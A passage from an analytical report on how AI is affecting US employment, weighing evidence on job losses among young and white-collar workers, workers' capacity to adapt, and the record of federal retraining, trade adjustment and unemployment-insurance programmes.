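| None | −17.9% | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% | Yes |
| Remote work | −15.2% | Yes |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1% | Only weakly |
| All three together | −8.0% | No |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the results, even though rates are an obvious alternative explanation because they began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction, where AI exposure is low. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office jobs.

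Adjusting for education changes the estimate much more, halving it from about 18% to about 9%. This adjustment can remove the effects of worse schooling during the pandemic and of any drop in demand for graduates that was unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, it also removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

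The timing is also ambiguous. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when office staff could work from home. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had undone the pandemic boom by about November 2022. If the whole decline were a return to normal, it should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling. This makes it hard to attribute the decline to the pandemic boom alone, though disrupted schooling and remote work could still have lasting effects.

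The weakest point may be how well the payroll sample represents the country. ADP's clients in the study are larger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same comparison in a large government survey for 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2%, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13.2% in the payroll data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. It also cites government administrative records that show a similar pattern by age and industry. Still, the true national gap could be much smaller than 19%.

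The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that focuses on workers, is more sceptical about AI's role. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people without degrees as well as among young graduates, although graduates are much more likely to work in exposed jobs. It also finds that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. This is good evidence that something broader than AI has weakened the job market for young people, but it is less useful against the payroll finding, which compares young people with one another and so already accounts for a slump that affects them all equally.

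Other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, according to a 2026 review by Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. This makes it less likely that a quirk of the ADP sample is the whole explanation. But ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022, so a decline that began that year probably had another cause at first.

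### Missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a second American estimate, which covers office workers of all ages. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, projected the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar jobs forward to the present. On that trend there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, but there are about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million.

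Of the roughly 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, about 700,000 were lost after April 2023. The other 800,000 or so would have been added if the earlier trend had continued. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. The researchers say employers are failing to hire these workers in the first place rather than laying them off, which agrees with the payroll study. They also found that in industries where AI is common, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was between 3% and 8% below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed in the wider economy.

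The estimate depends on the accuracy of the trend line, and it has no comparison group unaffected by AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. The 1.5 million figure is best read as the size of the slowdown in office hiring, of which AI caused some unknown part.

The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, the latest month reported, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000 (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). Yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Bill Adams, chief US economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, told Carbonaro that the country needs fewer new jobs to keep people employed because the workforce is ageing and immigration is lower. Unemployment can therefore stay low despite weak hiring, at least while fewer people are looking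 for work.

Office hiring may also be about to recover. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the share of jobs that were unfilled rose to 4.6% in October, the highest since May 2024, with finance and professional services leading the increase. Both fields rank high on most lists of work that AI could do. But the hiring rate held steady while openings rose.

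## Whether workers and institutions can adjust in time

So far, few Americans with established careers seem to have lost their jobs to AI. If layoffs come, how well workers adjust will depend largely on who loses their jobs. By one common measure, AI could do or speed up about 60% of a marketing manager's tasks and nearly as many of a court clerk's. But the manager probably has savings, lives near plenty of other employers and could do several other jobs, while the clerk may have none of those advantages.

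### Who could cope with losing a job

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, turned that difference into an index of adaptive capacity, a worker's means of getting through a job loss. It combines savings, skills, location and age, weighted equally. Savings are what a typical worker in the occupation could access quickly, minus unsecured debts, so homes, cars and businesses don't count. For skills, they compare each occupation with all the others and give more weight to matches with large and growing ones. Location is job density where people in the occupation work. A high share of workers aged 55 or over lowers the score, because older people who lose a job are less likely to find another. In the January 2026 draft, marketing managers score 1.00 and court clerks 0.11, so the average court clerk is better placed to get through a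 job loss than only 11% of American workers.

A January draft covering 356 occupations found that 6.1 million US workers were both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, 86% of them women (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*). The published version covers 300 occupations and puts the number at 3.3 million, or 2.5% of the workforce, most of them in clerical and administrative jobs. It also finds that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter have above-median adaptive capacity. Between the two versions, this well-placed group shrank by a tenth and the vulnerable group by almost half. The finding that most exposed workers are better placed than average therefore looks fairly solid, but the number of vulnerable workers seems to depend a lot on how the index is built.

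Much of the encouraging result comes from savings, which in the draft rise with AI exposure much more closely than transferable skills do (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.23). Savings help workers get through a long job search, but Manning and Aguirre found little evidence that they lead to better pay afterwards. For many exposed workers, a high score may therefore mean that they can afford to be out of work for longer, not that they have another job to go to. The index also covers only people who already have an occupation, so it is little help in assessing the prospects of graduates whom employers never hired.

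The index is weakest on the question of speed, because the evidence behind it comes mainly from local job losses, such as a plant closure, while other employers carried on as usual. An analyst whose skills suit twenty other office occupations is in a strong position if only analysts lose work, but those skills help much less if AI affects all twenty at once. Displaced workers would also compete with each other. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerical workers moving into child care, which has low AI exposure, in such numbers that they change the prospects of the people already there. The index is a reasonable guide to who would need help first if displacement were gradual, but it can't show that 23.9 million people would cope if displacement were sudden.

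### The record of retraining

The United States has run large federal retraining programmes since 1962, and economists still disagree about how well they work. People who sign up for a course may be more determined than people who don't, so they might have done better than the others even without it. The best way to rule this out is to assign the training by lottery.

Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, summarises two trials of US job training programmes. The first, from 1987 to 1992, tested programmes under the Job Training Partnership Act. By his account, it found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, and the gains that did appear were mostly short-lived. The second tested programmes under the Workforce Investment Act, which replaced the earlier Act. One-to-one counselling raised employment and earnings, but training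 raised neither in the 30 months after people enrolled, though Jacobs calls the evidence inconclusive. Thirty months is a short time to finish a course and make up the pay lost while training. The earlier programme also served only the most disadvantaged workers, so its results may not apply to an accountant with twenty years' experience.

Trade Adjustment Assistance is a closer parallel. It offered income support and training to people who had lost jobs because of imports, many of them after decades in the same line of work. Participants weren't randomly assigned, so evaluators compared them with similar displaced workers who hadn't joined. Jacobs reports that four years after the job loss, participants still worked less and earned slightly less than the comparison group. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) is more favorable,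 reporting that participants had almost closed the gap by then and were slightly ahead on some measures. Either way, they had given up a lot of income by that point. The evaluators put the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant, but warned that four years might be too short and that the Great Recession might have distorted the result.

The economist Benjamin Hyman later studied the same programme, where approval depended partly on luck. The Labor Department assigned each application to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more than others. Hyman compared workers who happened to get a lenient investigator with those who got a strict one. He estimated that retraining raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, at a cost of roughly $10,000 in lost income during the course. This is better evidence than matching provides, because luck had more to do with who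 got in. It suggests that retraining can work for people with established careers, but that they may wait years for the benefit.

The newest results are more encouraging still. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied training under the current federal law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. They used records of 1.9 million spells of training from 2012 to 2024 and matched trainees to similar workers who had received only job-search help. Before 2020, training raised the pay of people from exposed jobs by about $1,000 a quarter. By 2022 to 2024 the gain was about $3,000 a quarter, which is large for people who had typically earned around $40,000 a year. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from courses in skills that complement AI.

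There are two reasons to be careful with that figure. First, caseworkers decide who gets training, so entry depends less on the worker's own drive, but they may well pick the people with the best prospects. Second, the paper's first version, from August 2025, left out anyone without earnings in each of the three quarters before and after the programme. This excluded people who trained and then found no work, so those estimates show how much more trainees earned once they had jobs, but not whether training helped them get one.

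The other is the state of the labour market. In that first version, Hyman and colleagues found that the gains came mostly from the most recent years, when workers were hardest to find. They suggest that a certificate is worth more when employers have to consider people they would normally pass over. If so, much of the gain could disappear when AI displaces many people at once, because employers would again have plenty of applicants. This isn't certain, since an earlier review of more than 200 programmes pointed to better results when unemployment is high. Nobody has tested retraining in a labour market where AI was causing the unemployment.

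It's also unclear how many people make the move to safer work. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed more than 23 million records from the same federal programme and found that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. A significant share went back to their old field. Pay recovered, but perhaps only because people tend to join when their earnings are unusually low. The two papers measure different things. Jacobs and Canedy judge exposure by how routine the tasks are, and their records presumably include many people who received no training. Both papers could be right if changing to safer work pays well but few people manage it. Apprenticeships and other employer-led programmes had the highest success rate, although this may be partly because employers choose whom they take on.

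### Seats, instructors and the next job

A programme that works for about 150,000 people a year (1.9 million spells over 13 years) may not work for millions. The official count of displaced workers is already about seven times the number in the programme, and the fast path in the earlier illustration peaked at about 10 million a year. Not all displaced workers would need a course, and employers and colleges train people without federal money. But the gap is still large, and governments can't close it quickly because someone has to train the instructors first.

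Levy Yeyati proposes building retraining capacity before the peak. Seyed Morteza Emadi, who studies operations management at the University of North Carolina, has found conditions under which that would make things worse. He models retraining as a network of routes between occupations, where seats, instructors and certification slots limit how many people can get through. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The push to reskill workers displaced by AI could backfire* explains the problem, which he calls the capacity-adoption paradox. Suppose an insurer employs a thousand claims clerks, and a nearby college opens a large course in medical administration. Some clerks leave to take it. The insurer has to raise wages to keep the others, which makes it worth buying software that wasn't worth buying at the old wage. The insurer then automates the work, and the remaining clerks lose their jobs and find the course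 full.

In Emadi's model, adding retraining places backfires only if three conditions hold together. The displaced workers all need the same kind of retraining, the technology is good enough that a small rise in wages speeds up its use, and too few people are left doing the work by hand. If any one is missing, the extra places help as intended. There is little sign yet of the wave of departures that would trigger the problem, since Americans have been leaving their jobs less often since 2022. The model is a better argument for spreading new places across several occupations than for creating fewer of them. Emadi also proposes a levy on companies whose use of AI puts the most pressure on retraining, similar to a congestion charge at rush hour.

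Adding training places does little good if the courses prepare people for the wrong work. Jacobs reports that training organisers have trouble predicting which jobs will be in demand, and that workers often retrain from one automatable occupation into another. The first big federal programme, in the 1960s, typically trained women for clerical and administrative work. That was sensible for decades, but Manning and Aguirre now find the most vulnerable workers in those jobs. Trainees today go mostly into health care and transport, but some choose office administration, accounting and IT. If AI changes those fields within a few years, a course that takes ten years to pay off fully will be a poor investment.

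Equitable Growth is more optimistic about sectoral training, in which a provider trains people for particular jobs that local employers need to fill and helps them get hired. Jacobs agrees that the results have been very good, but questions whether such programmes add to the number of good jobs or only change who gets them. Short-staffed hospitals can hire a few hundred trainees, but they might not have jobs for a few hundred thousand.

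Cost is also an obstacle to retraining, especially for the people least able to adapt. A clerk without savings may be unable to stop working for a year to take a course, even if it is free.

### Help that arrives late

Trade Adjustment Assistance also shows how slowly an institution can respond to job losses that its founders predicted. Congress created the program in 1962 because it expected freer trade to put some people out of work, but officials approved no applications until November 1969. Workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss, and the commission that judged the claims applied this rule very strictly. Congress relaxed the rule in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then judged claims more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% to below 15%.

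The programme was no more ready for competition from China, which eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 it covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Some waited months or years after being laid off to get any help. Congress expanded the programme substantially in 2009, after many of those jobs had gone, and let it lapse in 2022. It now serves only workers whom officials had approved before then.

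With AI, it would be even harder to prove why a job disappeared. If a company buys new software, loses customers and stops hiring in the same year, its managers may not know how many jobs AI replaced. Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official who wrote Equitable Growth's March paper, concludes that most help should be available to anyone who loses a job, whatever the reason. He would add automatic eligibility for workers in high-risk occupations and a deadline for approving claims.

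Unemployment insurance already covers people whether they lose their jobs to automation, imports or a recession. States run it, so payments vary widely, and they typically last up to 26 weeks. Senate Democrats introduced a bill in October 2026 that would set national minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers, as Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Payments could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. That threshold suits a recession better than displacement by AI. More than seven million additional people nationally would have to be out of work for the rate to rise from November's 4.0% to 8.5%. A few million office workers could lose their jobs over several years without the rate coming close to that level, particularly if some stopped looking for work and were no longer counted as unemployed. Monroe (2026), in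 *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping displacement would call for other policies as well.

One of the more promising policies is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance offered workers over 50 up to $10,000 of the difference. Hyman and two other economists compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% over the first two years, and total earnings by $18,000 over four. The economists estimated that the scheme raised more revenue than it cost. It looks like a better offer than retraining for a 58-year-old who may never recoup the cost of a long course, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which skills will last. But it only helps if employers have jobs to offer, and it would become expensive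 if AI pushed wages down across many occupations at once. New applicants lost access to it in 2022, along with the rest of the programme.

Many Americans would also lose their health insurance with their job. Korinek worries about such links between benefits and employment. Congress added a health insurance tax credit to Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2002, but it did not help the much larger number of people outside the programme.

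Policy researchers have proposed many alternatives to existing support for displaced workers. Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, estimates the cost of a new kind of insurance for workers whom AI disrupts. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that labour unions run both unemployment benefits and retraining. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends closer monitoring and an assistance programme that could grow with the number of people affected. A Brookings framework would also slow displacement itself, combining "brakes" on automation with a stronger safety net.

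Two policy papers differ over how much to do before the damage is visible. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss does not justify waiting. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted and adaptable policies over sweeping ones, because the effects will be uneven. Benefits that expand automatically would partly satisfy both, since they would cost little if AI displaced few people. Congress tried something similar in 1974, when it created a trust fund for Trade Adjustment Assistance that was meant to grow with imports, but no administration ever put the fund into operation.

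### Schools and other slow institutions

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, doesn't expect AI to cause mass unemployment. He does expect it to change most jobs, and he thinks the larger problem will be the psychological, social and institutional strain of adjusting, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*. The losers he has in mind are Manhattan lawyers and strategy consultants. Their savings would protect their standard of living but not their status, and Cowen believes losing status hurts more than losing income. They would score well on an index of adaptive capacity, but the index doesn't measure this kind of harm.

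Cowen cites universities as an example of institutions that aren't adjusting. He argues that teachers complain about students using AI to cheat on tasks the students won't be doing in two or three years anyway. He may be too quick to dismiss these exercises, because people often need to practise a task before they can judge whether a machine has done it well. But colleges do have a timing problem. A student who started a four-year degree in the autumn of 2022 chose her subject before ChatGPT came out and graduated into a job market where young people in occupations exposed to AI had already fallen behind. If AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience, she would have gained more from a degree with a lot of supervised work, which colleges can't arrange without employers willing to take students on.

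Cowen estimates that 40% to 50% of the American economy, including government, higher education, health care and nonprofits, will be very slow to adjust to AI. This is why he expects AI to raise growth only from about 2% to 2.5% a year. The estimate is a rough one from a conference speech. If it is nearly right, colleges and benefit offices would be slow to help people who lose their jobs, but employers in these sectors would also be slow to replace their staff.

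Some of the most vulnerable workers might benefit from that delay. Manning and Aguirre found the highest shares of exposed workers with low adaptive capacity in college towns and state capitals, where universities and state governments employ many clerks and secretaries. If Cowen is right about those employers, their office staff may have more time to adjust than people who do the same work for an insurance company. The delay would protect only some vulnerable workers, though, because they live nearly everywhere. In nine out of ten local labour markets in the January draft, they made up between 3.1% and 5.2% of the workforce.
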